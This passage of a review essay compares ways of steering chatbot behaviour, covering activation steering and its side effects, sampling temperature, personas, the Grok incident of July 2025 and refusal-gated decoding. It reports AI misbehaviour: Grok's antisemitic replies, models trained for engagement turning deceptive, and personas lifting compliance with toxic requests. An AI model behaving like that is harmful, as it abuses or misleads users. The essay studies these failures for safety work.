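| Every token | 41.2 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| A random half | 30.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| The half most in need | 24.5 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| About half, with memory | 23.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
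| Prompting | 23.5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 42.4% | 46.3% |

Steering every token nearly doubled perplexity and made repeated trigrams nine times as common. The damage might have been greater without the penalty on repeated tokens and the limits on how far an activation could move, which every steered version had.

Steering about half the tokens avoided nearly all of this damage, if the method chose the right half. To score how much each token needs steering, the software multiplies its activation by the direction, number by number, and adds up the results. In the two-number example, the harmless average scores 3.4, the toxic average −1.6 and the token at (3, 2) −0.2. The simpler method steers every token that scores below a threshold, which the team sets so that half the tokens qualify, and leaves tokens that are already harmless unchanged.

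The version with memory also takes account of recent tokens. It works out how far the current token falls short of a target, $e_t$, and keeps a running average of the shortfall, $\bar{e}_t$, over roughly the last five tokens. The chance of steering the token is then

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\, e_t + \kappa_i\, \bar{e}_t,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The team set $\kappa_p$ to 1 and $\kappa_i$ to 0.2. With a starting chance $p_0$ of 0.2, a current shortfall of 0.3 and an average of 0.5, the chance is 0.6. A passage that keeps drifting toward toxicity therefore gets more steering than one with a single odd word.

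Choosing which tokens to steer also made steering more effective. In a separate test with shorter texts, steering a random half of the tokens lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the version with memory lowered it by 0.24. But in the team's earlier study, steering a random half of the tokens on Llama 3.1 8B kept more than 95% of full steering's toxicity reduction, so full steering steered many tokens unnecessarily. The team also found in that study that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so a developer has to tune the two together.

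### Is prompting a better choice?

In the table, prompting kept Gemma fluent, but both judges preferred the unsteered answers. This is weak evidence against prompting, because Gemma was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and the prompt was a long list of safety rules that ended by asking it to continue a text. A model trained as an assistant would probably handle a short safety instruction much better. It is also unclear why steering against toxicity should improve answers to ordinary requests, especially since the judges were told to ignore tone and safety.

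The preference for selective steering didn't extend to emotions, perhaps because fear can make even a fluent answer less useful. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma toward fear, the version with memory was more fluent than steering every token, with a perplexity of 25.4 against 48.6. Yet the judges preferred its answers to the unsteered ones only 44.6% and 46.2% of the time, while prompting came close to a tie.

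The samples differ in style. Given the opening "Let's be friends!!", the model with every token steered toward fear ended up writing about "dying alone". The version with memory wrote as a narrator who disliked the word "fear" but was afraid of public speaking. The prompted model wrote only "I'm scared!"

*CircuitSteer*, by Saadatinia and colleagues, also compares steering methods. Its own method steers at several layers at once, using features that are active together more often in toxic text than in harmless text and that point in similar directions from one layer to the next. The team had models continue 100 web texts, half of them toxic, and kept each method's strongest result that passed a fluency check. A perplexity ratio of 1 means perplexity is unchanged from the unsteered model.

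| Method | Gemma 2 2B: fall in toxicity | Perplexity ratio | Llama 3.1 8B: fall in toxicity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.053 | 1.27 | 0.110 | 0.80 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.022 | 1.02 | 0.090 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means, several layers | 0.070 | 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.83 |
| Steering selected attention heads | 0.119 | 1.12 | no usable setting | – |
| CircuitSteer | 0.113 | 1.32 | 0.128 | 0.51 |

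On Gemma, steering selected attention heads, the parts of a network that draw information from other words, reduced toxicity slightly more than CircuitSteer did and reduced fluency less. But CircuitSteer was the only one of nine methods with a usable setting in all eight tests of toxicity, anger and agreement with the user. Prompting did twice as well on Llama, which was trained to follow instructions, as on Gemma, and its score on Llama was within 0.02 of CircuitSteer's. Llama is also larger, so training may not explain the whole difference, but a developer whose model follows instructions well has good reason to try a prompt first.

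The low ratios for Llama also need cautious interpretation, because repetitive text has low perplexity too. In a test of its parts, CircuitSteer reached a ratio of 0.12 on the same Llama conversations, and the team counted that ratio as usable.

Steering also raises perplexity when there is little toxicity to correct. On harmless texts, Gemma's average toxicity was only 0.009 before steering. CircuitSteer raised the median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, and one-layer steering by difference of means raised it to between 41.8 and 46.0. If a chatbot's users are mostly polite, this increase would affect most of its conversations. Strong steering also lowered both models' accuracy on a general-knowledge test by about three percentage points. Saadatinia and colleagues describe this as preserving the models' abilities, which is fair for such strong steering, though the models did lose some accuracy.

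### Steering a whole conversation

A slight loss of fluency in one reply can grow over a conversation, since each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They told the model to deceive users about its mistakes or dismiss users' feelings, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. Another copy of the model played the user, for five turns in the honesty tests and ten in the compassion tests.

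They compared adding the same push to every token with two selective methods. One of these, mirroring, uses a boundary $m$ between the scores of good and bad examples. If a token's score $\rho$ falls below the boundary, the method moves it to the other side:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,v \quad \text{if } \rho < m.$$

In the two-number example, a boundary halfway between the two averages would be 0.9. With $\alpha$ at 1, a token scoring −0.2 moves by 2.2, to 2.0. A token scoring 0.8 moves by 0.2, and one scoring 3 doesn't move at all.

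All three methods restored honesty and compassion. The constant push produced the most repetition, measured by reused sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns, and replies meant to be compassionate became less coherent over the ten turns. Mirroring produced the least repetition, and in the honesty tests the model repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model instructed to be honest. Repetition also rose in the unsteered conversations, because a longer history gives the model more to repeat.

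How well a selective method works depends on its boundary. The third method moves every token below the boundary to one fixed target, and steering Llama toward honesty this way made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Activations from neutral text often fell near or below the boundary, so the method kept correcting text unrelated to honesty. Mirroring worked better because it barely moves tokens close to the boundary.

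In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper collapse. They steered three models between pairs of opposing values, such as self-direction and security, in ten-turn conversations about personal dilemmas. A language model rated each reply's coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings when the simulated user favored the value the model was steered toward. In these runs, the steering added a difference-of-means vector to the activations.

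| Steered toward | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| Universalism (concern for everyone) | 86 | 25 | 68 |
| Power | 61 | 85 | 92 |
| Self-direction | 88 | 91 | 93 |
| Security | 25 | 29 | 79 |

The low scores come from replies that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Steering the same model in the opposite direction often did no harm, and the harmful direction differed between models. Pushing toward universalism ruined the small Llama's replies but not Qwen's. A developer who tests only one direction could therefore miss the problem.

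Coherence collapsed even though the team had chosen the smallest steering strength with a clear effect. But they used one strength per model, and setting it separately for each direction might have prevented some of the collapse. Steering less when the activations already pointed the right way raised the small Llama's coherence from 25 to 78 for universalism and from 29 to 74 for security, though its replies were still clearly worse than unsteered ones.

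System prompts that asked for the same values kept coherence close to the unsteered level in all three models, but their effect tended to fade. When told to favor power, the small Llama did so at first, but by the seventh turn a measure of its activations pointed toward universalism, the value it favored by default. A user would notice looping text at once but couldn't tell from a fluent reply that the instruction had stopped working. The values comparison is less certain than the coherence comparison because it relies on a moderately accurate classifier and the team didn't check it against human judgments of the conversations.

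### Side effects on other behaviors

Even fluent steered text can differ from the original in ways the developer didn't intend. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such changes in three small models. They used five steering methods to change how the models handled hallucination (making things up), demographic bias or refusal, then retested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. If $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$ and $y'_d$ the score after steering, the side effect across $n$ datasets outside the target area is

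$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d (y'_d - y_d)^2}.$$

If one of four other scores changes by 10 points and the rest stay the same, the result is 5 points. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a decline. The result measures how much steering changes the other scores overall, and a developer has to look at each score separately to see whether steering did harm.

Social behaviors, such as flattering users or claiming human traits, changed most, along with moral and political judgments. The average change in these areas exceeded 10 points in Llama and was about 5 in the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2. The largest decline in social behavior was 76%. Steering meant to reduce hallucination also moved political answers by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

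Two precautions reduced the side effects. The team normally discarded any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary requests. Without this check, side effects often more than doubled. The team also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases, which usually reduced side effects for the same benefit. This second method worked poorly for bias because questions about bias were so similar to ordinary requests that the steering switched on too often.

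### Can developers predict them?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied many more behaviors, 67 in all, from conciseness to admitting uncertainty. For each behavior they could steer reliably, they generated replies to 96 prompts at five strengths within the range where the text didn't break down. A language model then scored every reply on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 replies for each of three models.

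Between 33% and 50% of the pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one behavior changed the other by a statistically significant amount. Each steered behavior therefore had 22 to 33 side effects. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, though the strongest exceeded a full point in one model. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the effects don't come merely from disturbing the network.

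Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. A developer who steers a chatbot to be livelier may therefore make it wordier. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so it explains only part of the pattern. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which steering toward harmless goals, such as a style of output, weakened a model's refusals.

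The side effects often depend on which behavior the developer steers. In one Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Developers sometimes look for side effects by checking whether two steering directions are similar, but the similarity is the same whichever behavior they steer, so it can't predict opposite effects. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

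Ong and colleagues instead predict side effects from ordinary, unsteered text. For each behavior $j$ they train a probe $r_j$, a simple formula that estimates from the activations how strongly a text shows the behavior. They also fit a map $W$ that predicts the activations a few layers later from those at the steered layer. The forecast for steering behavior $i$ is

$$\widehat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

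A positive result means that behavior $j$ should increase, and a negative one means it should decrease. For the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

A developer could use these forecasts to decide what to test first but would still need to test, since 22% to 32% of the predicted directions were wrong. The forecasts were also worse at finding the largest effects than a simple ranking of behaviors by how easily they usually change, though that ranking requires a large set of steering experiments, which the forecasts are meant to avoid. Other control methods also have side effects. Chang and colleagues found large ones when they asked models in plain words to change a single property of a text.

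### Steering during training instead

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) computes a steering direction for a character trait, called a persona vector, from the difference between replies that show the trait and replies that don't. It mainly studied evil, flattery and making things up. Steering against these traits after training worked but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. The paper also offers one way to avoid adding a direction while the model is in use.

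The alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during further training. Suppose a set of training conversations would shift those activations two units toward hostility. If the developer adds the two units, the model can fit the conversations without changing its parameters to produce the shift. When the developer stops adding them after training, much of the hostility disappears. In tests on two small models, this limited the unwanted traits and preserved general knowledge better than steering after training.

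Because nothing is added to the model's activations in use, this method avoids the repeated steering that made Gemma less fluent and Llama repeat itself. But the developer has to train the model, which activation steering normally makes unnecessary, and has to know in advance which traits the training data might encourage. The method also works best as prevention, so it helps less with a chatbot that is already hostile. And a test of general knowledge wouldn't show whether the model had become more repetitive or changed its tone, two of the problems that appeared when developers steered models in use.

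## Can making replies livelier make them toxic?

Preventative steering suits developers who know which traits they want to prevent. But a developer trying to make a dull chatbot livelier can also make it hostile by accident. This might happen when the developer makes word choice more random during decoding, gives the chatbot a style or persona, or instructs it to be engaging.

### Rare insults and many replies

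He and Glass observed that greedy decoding gives predictable but generic replies, while sampling gives more varied ones, some of them malicious. When they searched for messages that provoke hostile sentences, they found very few that worked under greedy decoding, so they concentrated on sampling. Their hit rates for sampling were between 12.6% and 36.6%, but these counted strings of words that few users would type. When the message also had to be plausible, the rates fell to 5.2% on Ubuntu, 13.6% on film subtitles and 21.0% on Switchboard. In one Ubuntu example, the message mentioned being unable to buy Photoshop, and the hostile reply was "you have no money".

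A reply that counts as a hit can still be extremely rare; "You have no money" could have a probability as low as one in 700 million. But most ordinary replies are individually just as rare, and a user who gets an insult hardly cares which one it is. The risk to users therefore depends on the total probability of all hostile replies.

Suppose that total is 0.1%. The chance of at least one hostile reply among $n$ samples is

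$$1-(1-0.001)^n,$$

which is about 1% for 10 samples, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A service that sends a million replies a day would send about a thousand hostile ones. Under greedy choice, asking the same question again adds no risk, because the reply is always the same.

A high temperature makes rare replies more common. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, which raises "Sure" to about 9%. The chance of getting "Sure" at least once in ten tries rises from about 10% to 62%. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that the higher the temperature, the more often a set of samples includes an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse.

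Sampling methods that exclude unlikely words, such as nucleus sampling, can reduce this risk. They are less likely to stop a reply like "you have no money", because every word in it is ordinary.

### Cheerful and cruel styles

Sampling makes all kinds of unusual replies more likely, while a style label favors one kind. Xu and colleagues tested several styles besides calm on their small Reddit chatbot. The table shows the share of replies that a safety classifier flagged and the share that contained a word from a list of offensive terms.

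| Style | Flagged by the classifier | Contains a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 85.9% | 37.2% |
| Hostile | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Angry | 65.7% | 55.8% |
| No style | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Relaxed | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Formal | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Cheerful | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Casual | 4.3% | 1.7% |

The classifier flagged cheerful replies less than a third as often as replies with no style, and slightly less often than formal ones. A livelier tone therefore doesn't have to be more offensive, although nobody rated how lively these replies were. Angry replies contained the most offensive words, but the classifier flagged cruel replies more often, so a word list would rank these two styles in the wrong order.

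Kind styles helped less when users were trying to cause trouble. In conversations where crowdworkers had goaded a chatbot, human judges rated 60.0% of replies safe with the calm style, compared with 62.2% with no style and only 21.1% with the hostile style. The gap between calm and no style is only four replies out of 180, so these results give no sign that a calm style protects a chatbot from provocation.

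### Playing a character

A persona sets many traits at once. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023 90 different personas, one at a time, such as a politician, a boxer or "a bad person". They told it to copy each persona's style and words, and collected more than half a million outputs.

In one test, the model responded to requests for comments about people, countries, religions, jobs and other subjects. In another, it continued the openings of texts that ranged from harmless to very toxic. The table shows average scores from Perspective, where 1 is the most toxic.

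| Persona | Comments on a subject | Continuing a text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The worst personas raised toxicity about sixfold in the first test, but most of its prompts asked for something bad about the subject, and the team kept only the highest score from each set of five outputs. If four outputs score 0.05 and the fifth scores 0.6, the recorded score is 0.6, although the average is 0.16. In the second test, with one output per prompt, playing a dictator raised the score only from 0.09 to 0.16.

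Personas also changed how often ChatGPT refused requests. When asked for something toxic, it complied about 13% of the time without a persona and 96% of the time when playing a bad person. Much of the danger probably came from the persona making it refuse less often.

That model is now outdated, and later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At first, models with a persona complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one. They also refused more harmless requests, such as being asked how to kill a Python script, so playing a character hadn't simply made them more permissive.

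As the conversations went on, the models drifted out of character and refused more of the harmful requests, until they refused about as often as models without a persona. The added risk was therefore greatest at the start, when the persona was strongest. The study measured refusals rather than insults, so it doesn't show whether the characters' language also became milder.

Recent models are also poor at playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model scored each performance, starting from 5 and deducting points for every lapse from character. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains.

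The models often replaced a villain's subtle manipulation with open aggression. A chatbot that is supposed to play a quiet schemer may therefore be both insulting and unconvincing. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible. But only 2.6% of the characters in the collection they drew on were villains. If villains are similarly rare in the models' training data, a shortage of examples could be part of the reason.

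Prompting a model to play a positive character seems to be a weak defence. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) notes that it brought only limited protection in early studies, and proposes training a safety-minded role into the model's parameters instead, so that the role doesn't depend on a prompt.

### When the funniest joke wins

Jokes are a good test of whether liveliness encourages toxicity, because a joke has to surprise people. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models complete 10,000 jokes, with and without instructions to speak like a famous comedian. A language model judged 34.6% of the ordinary jokes toxic, compared with 39.3% of those in a comedian's style. A toxicity classifier gave much higher figures, 70.9% and 75.8%, but a similar rise of about five percentage points.

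Toxic jokes also tended to get higher humor scores, though the correlation was weak (0.21). It could still matter if a developer generates several jokes and keeps the one with the highest score, or trains a model to raise that score, because the system would then favor toxic jokes even if no one asked for them. One of the humor scores came from a model trained on Reddit votes, which may have learned to score offensive jokes highly because that community liked them.

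People's ratings support only part of this. Dogra and colleagues also examined satirical headlines that people had rated as funny or not. For all three models that wrote the headlines, the funny ones contained stereotypes more often (20.5% against 9.1% for GPT-4), but toxicity did not consistently rise with humor. GPT-4's funny headlines were slightly more often toxic than its unfunny ones (87.2% against 85.5%), while ChatGPT-3.5's were less often toxic (86.4% against 92.1%).

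Asking the models for jokes that weren't offensive reduced toxicity only a little. The share of toxic jokes fell from 48.2% to 46.3% for one model and from 27.1% to 26.1% for the other. The share with stereotypes fell further, from about 61% in both models to 52% and 44%. Stereotypes were more likely than usual in this test because the team took the openings from jokes with stereotypical punchlines.

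### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of an instruction to be engaging going wrong is Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X. xAI later said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, unexpectedly restored a set of discarded instructions. By the next morning, the company was seeing bad replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok made antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

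Sixteen members of Congress later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. In its first public response, which appears in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. On July 9, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company apologized late on Friday, July 11, and blamed three instructions, which the software developer Willison (2025) also reproduced:

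- Speak bluntly, without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
- Understand the tone, context and language of a post, and reflect them in the reply.
- Reply like a human, "keep it engaging", and don't repeat information that is already in the post.

The last of these instructions was a single line calling for livelier and less repetitive replies. According to xAI, the instructions made Grok set aside its core values in some cases to give an engaging answer, and also made it reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the instruction about tone, which it said led Grok to match earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

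This explanation comes from the company, which says it found the three lines through experiments but doesn't separate their effects in its statement. The request to be engaging might have done little harm by itself. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post leads more directly to hate speech when the post is hateful, but it doesn't easily explain why Grok made Nazi references in some replies to users who hadn't prompted it to.

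To fix Grok, the company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Because all three instructions went at once, we can't tell from Grok's recovery which one mattered most. A clearer test would run the same model on the same threads with each of the eight possible combinations of the instructions and compare the replies.

Other causes were possible. The letter from Congress mentions an incident in May 2025, when Grok wrote that it was skeptical that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". In the letter, members of Congress asked what tests xAI ran before releasing updates, and whether those tests covered antisemitism. A test on hostile threads might have caught the July problem, since Grok was producing bad replies within hours.

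Training a model to win an audience can also make it less safe. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studied models optimized to compete for sales, votes and social media attention. Small gains in success came with larger increases in deception, disinformation and encouragement of harmful behavior, even when the models were told to stay truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths, and the model's post raised the number to 80. The experiments give stronger evidence than the Grok incident that seeking engagement can cause harm by itself. But most of the harm was dishonesty rather than insult, so a toxicity classifier would probably miss it.

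### Writing abuse on purpose

Researchers sometimes deliberately make a model more toxic. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wanted to help software detect violence against women and girls. Abusers often use messages to monitor, threaten or isolate someone, and the pattern may only become clear over weeks. Real conversations of this kind are private and hard to share, so most earlier research has looked at single sentences or posts.

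The team generated more than 6,000 dialogues across 200 invented cases. They based the cases on British crime definitions and statistics, and on patterns from published reviews of domestic homicides. A language model wrote the conversations, and the team then used activation steering to rewrite some of the abuser's messages, such as threats and accusations. They matched the strength of the abuse to the stage of the story and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. They released the dialogues under a data-use agreement.

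Human raters gave the full dataset 4.57 out of 5 for realistic toxicity and 4.75 for coherence. On the ten cases also used to compare methods, the steered dialogues scored 4.40 for realistic toxicity, the same as conversations DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated directly. GPT-5.2 scored 4.10, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Steering's main advantage may therefore be control over where the abuse appears and how severe it is, rather than greater realism.

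The project also shows that toxicity can be set separately from the rest of a conversation. The team deliberately made the rewritten messages hostile and left the victim's replies and the ordinary exchanges unchanged.

### Do safe replies have to be alike?

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the purpose of a reply. A model should keep to the same safety limits however someone words a request, but users want different ideas in conversation and creative work. Improving a model for one purpose can therefore make it worse for another.

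Dhingra's example suggests how a reply can be both safe and varied. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, every reply should avoid recommending dangerous doses, but a good reply can offer a range of treatments.

A short calculation shows why the two aims needn't conflict. Let $u$ be the total probability of unsafe replies to a message. The entropy of the replies, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, splits into three parts:

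$$H = \big[-u\ln u-(1-u)\ln(1-u)\big] + (1-u)\,H_{\text{safe}} + u\,H_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

$H_{\text{safe}}$ and $H_{\text{unsafe}}$ measure the variety among safe and unsafe replies, respectively. A developer can raise $H$ without increasing $u$ by spreading probability across a larger number of safe replies.

A chatbot that gives one safe reply 98% of the time and one insult 2% of the time has an entropy of about 0.1 nats. If we treat each reply as a single choice, a temperature of 2 raises the entropy to about 0.38 nats but also raises the insult's share to 12.5%. A chatbot with twenty equally likely safe replies has an entropy of about 3.0 nats and gives no insults.

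Click, a method that trains against bad replies, produced both the safest and the most varied replies in its team's comparison. Howard and colleagues' method does not require retraining the chatbot. Their system begins a reply with greedy decoding. If the opening matches a known form of refusal, the system completes and returns that reply. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples a new reply at a high temperature.

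At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals that seven open models gave under greedy decoding, while the new method kept 98.3%. The method still used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the models didn't refuse, so it barely reduced the variety of those replies. It increased the typical response time by 2% to 4%.

The method works partly because refusals are so repetitive. When one Qwen model was given a set of harmful requests, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I", so a few words are usually enough to recognize a refusal. The system can then keep refusals repetitive while letting other replies vary.

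The method preserves needless refusals along with useful ones, and it can't help when the model would have answered a harmful request anyway. It also wouldn't stop a chatbot from politely agreeing with a bigot, because such a reply doesn't begin with a refusal.

For prompts that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, sampling at temperature 2 produced a harmful reply only 0.72% to 1.40% of the time. The prompts came from safety tests, so the rate in ordinary chat is probably lower.
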